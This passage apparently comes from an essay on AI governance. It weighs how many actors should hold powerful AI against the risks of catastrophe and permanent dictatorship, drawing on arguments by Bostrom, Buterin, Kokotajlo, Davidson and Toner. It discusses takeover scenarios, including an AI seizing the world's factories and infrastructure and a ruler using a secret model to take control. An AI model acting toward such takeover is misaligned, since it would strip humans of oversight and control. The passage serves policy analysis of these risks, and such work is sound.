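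The two disasters also need a common scale. Bostrom's threshold measures deaths and lost output, but a permanent dictatorship might involve neither. Someone who considers such a dictatorship four times as bad as a catastrophe would multiply c by four, which doubles the best number of holders.

Who the holders are matters as well as how many there are. Ten governments that inspect one another would probably have a lower a and a lower c than ten companies under no supervision. The number of people who control a system can also differ from the number who check it. Kokotajlo, who agrees with Buterin that a single dominant AI is not the only path, wants international control that is "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is. Noah Weinberger, a commenter, doubted that China and the United States would accept an enforceable treaty, since each can veto the council's decisions.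 Tom Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason against putting all development into one project, because if taking over the world's factories and infrastructure takes years, a trustworthy AI that was six months behind could still organise a defense.

Keeping N small can raise c. On Toner's account, enforcement has to become more invasive as a fixed capability gets cheaper, so a government that holds N at ten will need more power over its citizens each year. A small N might therefore be safest at first and become more dangerous the longer it lasts. N is also easier to raise than to lower, because a government can publish a secret model but nobody can recall published weights. Secrecy may also have irreversible effects, since nobody may be able to remove a ruler who has used a secret model to take control.
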